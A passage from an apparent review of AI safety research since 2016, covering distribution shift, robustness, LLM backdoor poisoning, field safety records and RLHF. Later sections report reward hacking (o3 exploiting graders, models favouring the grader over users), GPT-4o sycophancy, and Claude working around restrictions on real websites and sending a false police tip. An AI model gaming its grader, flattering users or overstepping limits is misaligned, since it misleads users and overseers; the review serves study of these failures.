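A small example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three yes-or-no classifiers make independent mistakes, and each is equally accurate on both answers. On unlabelled data, the first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. Let *b* be twice a classifier's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0. Two classifiers agree with probability (1 + *b*₁*b*₂)/2, so

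*b*₁*b*₂ = 0.48, *b*₁*b*₃ = 0.32, *b*₂*b*₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *b*₁² = 0.64. If *b*₁ is 0.8, we can infer without any labels that the first classifier is right 90% of the time and the others 80% and 70%.

However, *b*₁ = −0.8 fits equally well, and would mean the first classifier is right only 10% of the time. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a model that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart. Someone then swaps the two names. Nobody can detect the swap from unlabelled pictures, so their method assumes the model is at least roughly aligned with the right labels.

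With that assumption, the result covers many categories and several ways of scoring mistakes, and it holds even if the new data looks completely different from the old. The number of unlabelled examples needed does not depend on how many features an input has. The weak point is the assumption of independence. Café noise distorts every part of a recording at once, so three parts may agree on the same wrong word, and the estimated accuracy will then be too high. Steinhardt and Liang showed that independence within subtypes, such as each way of writing a 4, can be enough, but this is still an assumption about unlabelled data.

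Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new data can be determined only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave just one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier, and no estimation method works for every kind of shift.

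In an invented example, half the patients at an old hospital are ill. A medical test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so a classifier that follows the test is wrong 15% of the time. At a new hospital, only 17% of tests are positive. If this is because illness is rarer there and the test is still positive for the same proportions of ill and healthy patients, then 10% of patients are ill and the error rate is 11%. If instead patients with a given test result are as likely to be ill as they were at the old hospital, as covariate shift requires, the error rate is 17%. Both explanations fit the same unlabelled results, so no calculation from them can determine which error rate is correct.

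Garg and colleagues nevertheless proposed a practical method, *average thresholded confidence*. An engineer measures the model's accuracy on old labelled examples, say 85%, and finds the confidence threshold that the model exceeds on 85% of them. If that threshold is 0.7 and the model exceeds it on only 60% of the new examples, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 60%. The confidence figures needn't be calibrated, as long as the share of examples above the threshold keeps matching the accuracy.

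On image and text datasets, including WILDS and damaged ImageNet pictures, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than earlier methods' estimates. Garg and colleagues accept that the method must fail on some shifts. It will miss any drop in accuracy that leaves the model's confidence unchanged.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites several studies in which confidence, or agreement between models, predicted accuracy on unlabeled shifted data. Accuracy estimation under common kinds of shift has therefore *progressed*. The original goal of a reliable estimate after any shift was impossible as posed.

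### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. Suppose an engineer has 99 labelled examples that the model did not train on. The engineer scores how badly the model did on each one, for instance as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the right answer. The 90th smallest of these 99 scores becomes the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

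If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties), so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the threshold. This argument works for any model and any distribution of data, though a bad model produces bigger sets. It requires only *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this requirement because the new example then differs systematically from the other 99.

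The guarantee weakens as the shift grows. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves for its own setting that the guarantee drops by no more than the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A distance of 2 percentage points would turn a 90% guarantee into 88%. But for the two bell curves with centres 3 apart, the distance is about 87 points, leaving a guarantee of about 3%. Actual coverage might be much higher, but nobody could guarantee it. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that finite samples of arbitrary distributions are not enough to estimate this distance accurately.

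The guarantee also holds only on average. If 10% of recordings are noisy, sets that include the right word for 94.4% of clear recordings and 50% of noisy ones still include it for about 90% overall. A developer may want a separate guarantee for each category, so that a medical system covers tumours as reliably as healthy tissue. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if both the inputs and their relation to the answers may change, no method can usefully guarantee this without new labels or further assumptions. The proof constructs two situations with the same observable data but different right answers, so a method that meets the guarantee in one must include many needless answers in the other.

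*CARE* (2026) adds a conformal safety check to medical summaries and limits how often they leave out important information. The formal guarantee no longer holds when someone sets the threshold on one dataset and uses it on another. Even so, 19 of 20 such transfers stayed within the 15% limit, and the exception reached 15.5%. The thresholds were cautious enough to offset much of the difference between datasets.

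*Available Guardrails* (2026) reports worse results for systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When requests outside a system's scope rose to 30% of the total, only 75% of the system's answers were right. Exact reweighting raised this to 94%, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. Reweighting can't help if the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, because it relies on changes in the inputs. Monitoring was also slow to detect such changes, with only about an 11% chance of revealing a small one in 2,000 checks.

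### When strange inputs are detectable

A detector trains only on familiar inputs but has to recognise strange ones without being told anything about them. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues (not the team that studied CLIP's training data) examined when this is possible. They call detection *learnable* if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, can get arbitrarily close to the best detector in a chosen family. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and strange data under consideration.

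If familiar and strange inputs can overlap, no algorithm can do this for all combinations of the two. In the bell-curve example from the last section, treating larger values as stranger gave an AUROC of about 92%. If the strange values centre on −2 instead of 2, the same detector scores 8%, and the best detector treats smaller values as stranger. The training data is the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't use it to determine which detector is better. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves impossibility results for both AUROC and error rates.

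Even when familiar and strange inputs never overlap, detection may not be learnable, because any finite set of familiar examples leaves gaps where strange inputs might fall. For ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the number of possible pictures can be enormous. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows 256³⁰⁷² pictures, and the theorem guarantees success only as the training data grows without limit.

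Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result by disproving a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They showed that detection may not be learnable even if familiar and strange inputs don't overlap and the algorithm can use any detector and any number of examples. But detection is learnable if every strange input is more than some known distance from all the familiar ones. A detector can then accept inputs within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. Detection is also learnable without such a gap if the density of either kind of data changes smoothly enough.

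This fits the experimental record, where most of the progress was on pictures clearly unlike the training data. The rule of accepting only what lies near a training example closely resembles the nearest-neighbour method, but it can need a huge number of examples. If a square is divided into cells a tenth of its width, putting one example in each cell takes 100 examples. Doing the same for a ten-dimensional cube takes 10 billion. The problem of detecting any strange input is impossible as posed, but detecting clearly different inputs is only hard. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

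### What resistance to attack costs

Resisting small adversarial changes is a different kind of problem, because the attacker's limits are known in advance. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that even in a simple model of the data, learning to resist attacks can take far more examples than learning to classify ordinary inputs. The result holds for every training algorithm and type of network.

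A hypothetical example shows how such a gap can arise. Each input has 40,000 features, and each feature is +1 or −1 depending on the category, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. A learner must work out which sign of each feature goes with which category. From one labelled example, it gets about 54% of these signs right, barely better than guessing. It then classifies an input by adding up all the features, flipping those it thinks point the other way, and this score gives the right category about 94% of the time. The score favours the right category by only about 3,200 on average, and an attacker who can change every feature by 0.5 can cut it by 20,000, so the classifier is almost always wrong under attack. With 64 examples, the learner gets about 79% of the signs right, and its accuracy under the same attack reaches 94%.

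Not all of the extra data has to be labelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and answers that change when an attacker alters the input. Measuring the second part requires no labels, because it depends only on whether the answer stays the same. They proved that with enough unlabelled data, learning to resist attacks can be almost as easy as ordinary learning. The CIFAR-10 record jumped in 2019 when researchers added unlabelled pictures, but it later plateaued, so extra data has not been enough. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple settings, more data even widens the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard models.

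Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can exist. Suppose one strong feature gives the right category 95% of the time, and small changes can't reverse it. Another 10,000 weak features each average 0.03 in the direction of the right category, with noise of standard deviation 1. Their sum gives the right category 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each weak feature by 0.06 can shift every average to 0.03 in the wrong direction, which makes the sum wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that must resist this attack does better to rely on the strong feature and accept 95% accuracy. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) stresses that the trade-off in examples like this persists even with unlimited data and the best possible classifier.

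In a world like that, 99.9% accuracy both with and without an attack is impossible. The theorem doesn't show that photographs are like this. In Bartoldson and colleagues' test, people could still identify many of the attacked pictures that fooled the record model, so those pictures still contained enough evidence for the right answer. Howe and colleagues' language-model classifiers lost little or no ordinary accuracy when trained against attacks. The drop in accuracy for robust image classifiers may therefore come partly from the training method.

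### A certificate from random noise

Certified defences end the cycle of defence and attack within their stated limits. The best-known method for large networks is *randomized smoothing*. Others proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the exact size of its guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

A computer adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy with an ordinary network, and gives the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the most common answer has probability *p*_A, and the next most common has *p*_B. No change to the picture smaller than

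*R* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

can alter the final answer. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it. For noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so

*R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

The guarantee holds even for the worst possible network consistent with those probabilities. When an attacker moves the picture, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. A move of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, just enough to lower the worst network's 90% to 50%. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the network. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so the method can be used with networks of any size.

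The radius is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1). A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 of the 255 levels in one value, or about 3 levels in each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. The usual benchmark allows a change of 8 levels in every value, a distance of about 1.74, so this certificate would not cover changes that large.

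The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the computer can only estimate the probabilities by sampling. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same answer, *p*_A is at least 93.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75 when the noise is 0.5. Using 10,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation and, if they all agree, roughly doubles the radius to about 1.6.

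Certified defences have progressed. Smoothing was the first certified method to work on anything as large as ImageNet, and in 2026 *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* still lists it as one of the main routes to a certificate. Another route is to calculate how fast a network's scores can change and compare that with the top answer's lead. Neither offers much protection against someone who can type anything into a chatbot.

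### Corrupted training data

An attacker may also tamper with the data before training. The simplest version of this problem is to estimate a dataset's average after an attacker has replaced 5% of the data. The ordinary average fails because a single extreme value can move it any distance. For a single feature, the median solves the problem. If the data follows a bell curve, pushing 5% of the points to one extreme moves the median by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

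Estimating the average under attack is much harder when the data has many features. If the attacker shifts the median of each of 10,000 features by 0.07 standard deviations, the combined error is 0.07 × √10,000, or 7 standard deviations. Statisticians had known better estimators for decades, but *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) explains that these were too hard to compute for many features, and that the easier alternatives worked poorly.

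*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) solved this problem in the year of the first workshops. Its algorithms run in a reasonable time, and their error depends on the fraction of corrupted data instead of growing with the number of features. They rely on the fact that corrupted points can't move the average far without increasing the variance. To move the average by one standard deviation, 5% of the points must lie about 20 standard deviations away in roughly the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 20. An algorithm can look for directions with too much variance, give less weight to the points responsible, and repeat. Some error is unavoidable with any algorithm, because an attacker who controls 5% of the data can make two slightly different distributions look the same.

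Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a huge training set can be unsafe even if only a tiny fraction of it is bad. The team, from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the training data they planted documents meant to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

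Nearly the same number of poisoned documents was enough for every size of model. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would have meant about 43 times as much poison for the largest dataset as for the smallest. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data.

The experiment doesn't contradict the theorems. Robust estimation limits how far bad data can move an average, but a backdoor can leave a model's average behaviour almost unchanged because it affects only inputs that contain the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that appears nowhere else, the poisoned documents are a tiny fraction of the dataset but the only ones that show the model how to respond to that phrase, so adding clean data doesn't dilute them.

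These were the largest experiments of their kind at the time, but 13 billion parameters is small for a language model, and the pattern may not continue at every scale. If it does, attacks become relatively easier as training sets grow, because the attacker's task stays the same size while the developer has more documents to check. Robust estimation has clearly progressed since 2016. For language models, the evidence on how much bad data an attacker needs is unfavourable to defenders, and Souly and colleagues call for more research on defences.

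## Records of systems in use

The organisers of the Barcelona workshop named self-driving cars as a use where mistakes can have serious consequences, and these cars now have one of the most detailed published safety records of any system that learns from data. Most of that record comes from Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in parts of several American cities. Its published safety figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

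### Crash rates

The table compares Waymo's crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with the roughly 58 that average local drivers would have had.

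Waymo's crash rates are hard to compare fairly with those of human drivers because Waymo has to report minor crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, whereas people often report nothing. Its main results therefore leave out minor crashes. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. This adjustment favours Waymo, but the result doesn't depend on it. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's researchers, describes the method and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

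The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. From reports covering 2021 to 2024, the institute counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, 22% of the total. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure almost matches Waymo's own. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute relied on Waymo for the mileage.

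The gains also vary by type of crash. On Waymo's figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human rate, but rear-end crashes were only 48% below it. Rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The count ignores fault, so it includes crashes in which a human driver ran into a Waymo taxi.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Even if its cars had never been in a fatal crash, 271 million miles would be too few to rule out a true rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the American average for deaths on all roads.

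### A death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

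| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her; software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar classification switched between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle that was not moving |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognised an emergency but held back braking for one second |
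| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. At 2.6 seconds, the car was about 50 metres away. Had the software predicted that she would keep walking, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding its own braking limits.

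This case is close to what the workshop organisers had asked about under "awareness". The engineers could have recognised the problem without a better detector, because a system that keeps switching an object's label between vehicle and unknown has not reliably identified it. Slowing down is the conservative response. Uber had chosen to delay emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, which also make out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors hard to use.

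Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, and relied on the person in the driver's seat. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for the weak risk assessment and supervision that contributed to it.

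### School buses and a power cut

Waymo's known failures are less deadly, but some have been hard to fix. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing such buses, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo updated the software of more than 3,000 cars and said it had finished by mid-November. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents that led the regulator to open a new inquiry in November 2026 happened after that update.

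In one case, a remote human worker made the mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a January morning in Austin when an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car asked a remote assistance agent in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had acted cautiously and asked a person, as people had called for in 2016, but the person's answer made it less safe.

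Later that month, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB found that the car was travelling at 17 mph before it braked, and that the child reported minor injuries.

Asking for help can also fail when many cars ask at once, as Waymo's did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they got past more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests created a backlog, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* describes a later hearing at which San Francisco officials heard that at least three cars had hindered emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes.

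Research on abstention usually treats each request for help as separate, but a shift often affects a whole fleet at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026. If a tenth of the cars asked a question in the same minute, and each answer took a minute, the last car would wait more than four minutes.

### Where the safety came from

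Waymo's good record does not show that anyone solved the research problems of 2016. Before its cars enter a new area, Waymo maps the lanes, kerbs, signs and crosswalks in detail, which removes much of the distribution shift. The cars carry lidar, radar and many cameras, plus separate backup systems for braking, steering and collision avoidance. None of the cities in the crash comparison gets much snow.

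The mixture of sensors resembles Liang and colleagues' idea that agreement between independent sources is evidence of being right. Fog that blurs a camera image may leave the radar signal clear, so camera and radar errors are more independent than errors from three parts of one recording. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Fortune (2025) that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net". He argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate and that safe driving at scale takes more than better AI.

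Uber's car in Tempe also used lidar, radar and cameras on a mapped route, stayed below 45 mph and had a person on board to take over. Something other than sensors and maps must therefore account for much of the difference between that car and Waymo's, and better perception and prediction are likely candidates. Waymo uses learned models for much of this perception and prediction. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one large model behind the software that drives, the simulator that tests it and the "critic" that looks for its mistakes. In August 2026 Waymo (2026) described a further division, in which fast processing controls the car while a slower model that handles both images and language reasons about rare situations.

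It is harder to judge how much remote help contributes. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often people assist their cars, and all seven refused to say, according to its March 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's staffing figures give only a loose upper limit. If each request took a minute, 70 agents working without a break could answer about 700,000 a week, or one for every six miles the fleet drives. The true number could be a hundred times smaller. But Waymo has more than 40 cars for each agent, so the agents can't be driving the cars.

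Nobody outside Waymo can therefore say how much each part contributes to the 82%. Accuracy in use has *progressed* for cars in mapped cities. The general question of how a system should cope with places unlike its training data mattered less to this progress, because Waymo mostly avoids such places until it has prepared for them.

### A sepsis alarm and surgical robots

Hospitals have had a harder time limiting shift. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them.

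The model's AUROC was 63%, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own documents. At the threshold Wong and colleagues examined, it raised an alarm in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alarms were correct, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Alarms are most useful for patients whose doctors have not yet noticed the danger, but the model caught only 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Distribution shift may explain part of the drop in AUROC, since Epic had developed the model at three other health systems. But Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently, so their AUROC figures are not directly comparable.

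A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the model was partly detecting what doctors already suspected. Using scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above others 87% of the time. Using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection, it did so 53% of the time. A doctor's suspicion affects what goes into the patient's record, which a model can then use in its predictions.

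Epic has since released a version that hospitals can fit to their own patients. In a 2023 survey, 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data (Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*). A single test would not reveal later changes in patients or equipment.

Surgical assistants, the other use that the 2016 organisers had in mind, still do little on their own. Lee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 49 surgical robots cleared for sale in the United States and found that 86% only assisted a surgeon who stayed in control. In *SRT-H* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), a research robot clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight gallbladders it was tested on, without human help. The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so the robot did not have to deal with bleeding or breathing movements.

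### Learning what people want

Value learning has changed everyday products more than any other topic in the calls. Its main method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Two members of the team, Christiano and Amodei, had also co-written the 2016 paper. The team wanted to train an agent on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as doing a backflip.

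A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each moment a score that explains these choices. If the scores in the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the reward model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)]

With totals of 3 and 2, for example, the predicted chance that the person picks the first clip is 73%. If the person picks the second, training lowers *R*₁ and raises *R*₂. Meanwhile, the agent learns to get a high score from the reward model, and the person compares clips of its new behaviour.

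A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. This was also progress on scalable oversight, because people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. But one robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera instead, because its reward model was trained on judgments from people who mistook this for grasping.

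Training on human feedback went from teaching backflips to training assistants in about five years. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, had people rank a language model's answers, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then trained the language model to score well on it. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Other laboratories repeated the approach, and it became a standard part of making a chatbot, often with AI systems supplying some of the judgements.

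Learning what people value has clearly progressed, as measured by people's preferences between outputs. But the organisers also wanted a value function that balances every relevant consideration, and a machine that acts sensibly while it is unsure of that function. A standard reward model gives one score with no measure of uncertainty, and when raters disagree it learns a kind of average.

### The return of reward hacking

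In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. Results from the standard tests had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

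Reward hacking returned with coding models, in a form closer to the cleaning robot that covers up the mess. Developers now train models on tasks that a program can score, such as making code pass a set of tests, and a model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks. When asked to speed up a program, for instance, it found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed. On a larger set of software tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought one reason for the difference was that the model could see how the scoring worked in the research tasks.

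Such counts don't show whether a model is trying to please its grader or has just picked up bad coding habits. The two are hard to separate because the grader usually rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it did.

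Later versions sided with the grader more often. Because all the versions came from the same run, this is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to optimize for the grading itself. It doesn't show how often released models behave this way, because developers add safety training and real grading rarely involves an explicit conflict with users. The result concerns one model family, and the beliefs were artificial.

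Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as agents became more capable, and by 2026 it was again a practical concern for developers. No consistent series of measurements goes back to 2016, so nobody can say how its rate has changed. Work on people's preferences has progressed, but reward hacking remains unsolved, so the verdict for this item is split.

### Watching models at work

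Language models can now act on websites and in other software, so their mistakes can directly affect those systems. In *Investigating Unintended Model Actions in Our Evaluations and Internal Use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

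In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police objected to the two months it took to detect and report the incident. Monitoring is judged partly by how quickly it detects problems, and two months is slow for a company watching its own model.

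The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

One question in the April 2016 call was how humans could meaningfully monitor a system and intervene. No person can read everything that a widely used model writes, so developers now mostly ask how well one AI system can monitor another, and people look mainly at what the monitor flags. No developer regularly publishes the share of failures that this monitoring catches, so there is no trend to score.

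### Whether organisations are to blame

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue that the 2016 paper focused on the wrong sources of danger. They compared three of its five problems with real cases and found that official reports rarely gave a technical malfunction as the cause. In Tempe, Uber's managers could have checked recordings of their drivers but rarely did. In a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, a Tesla driver could have overridden Autopilot but had come to rely on it too much. Raji and Dobbe want researchers to start from real accidents, study errors in ordinary engineering, and give the people affected a say in what counts as safe. Dobbe returned to the theme in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

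The cases in this section allow a rough test.

| Case | What the model got wrong | What people or organisations got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Never recognised a pedestrian | Distracted operator; delayed braking; poor supervision |
| Austin school bus, 2026 | Drove on although the stop arms were out | Remote agent gave the wrong answer |
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Unsure at some dark traffic lights | Too few people to answer |
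| Sepsis alarm, 2021 | Ranked patients poorly | Wide adoption before much independent testing |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Learned to flatter | Release despite testers' doubts |
| False police tip, 2026 | Sent false information to a real site | Live access during testing; slow detection |

Every row has an entry in the last column, which supports Raji and Dobbe. The power cut is their strongest example. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) report similar evidence from security in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. When they attacked machine learning products with millions of users, they often found the weakness in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each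 model more accurate would not have fixed it.

But every row also has an entry in the middle column. In the Tempe crash, the car misread the scene and the operator wasn't looking, and the crash would probably not have happened if either had done better. Naming the operator as the probable cause does not show that the software mattered less. Uber needed an operator only because its software was unreliable, and people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. A more reliable car doesn't need that operator, although Waymo still relies on some human judgement from remote agents, who can make mistakes.

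Conflicting dates weaken one of Raji and Dobbe's examples. They say that a cancer centre in Texas dropped IBM's Watson, which recommended treatments, because it could not adapt to a drug breakthrough in 2018, but the article they cite for the end of the project dates from 2017. They are also a little unfair to the 2016 paper, whose definition of accidents includes mistakes in implementation. Amodei and colleagues gave organisations little attention, though they did not deny their importance, and a reader who knew only their five problems would have been poorly prepared for the power cut.

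The criticism therefore adds to the 2016 lists but does not replace them. It applies least well to reward hacking. Better management might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI would still have needed a way to write a reward that a model can't exploit.

### What field records leave out

Failure counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much a system was used. The insurance institute found 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, and 10 for Zoox, another taxi company, but it could not say whether either drove well because neither had published its mileage. The companies that do publish may also be the ones with good results. Waymo publishes its mileage, but its rates combine several years and different versions of its software, so they could hide a recent decline.

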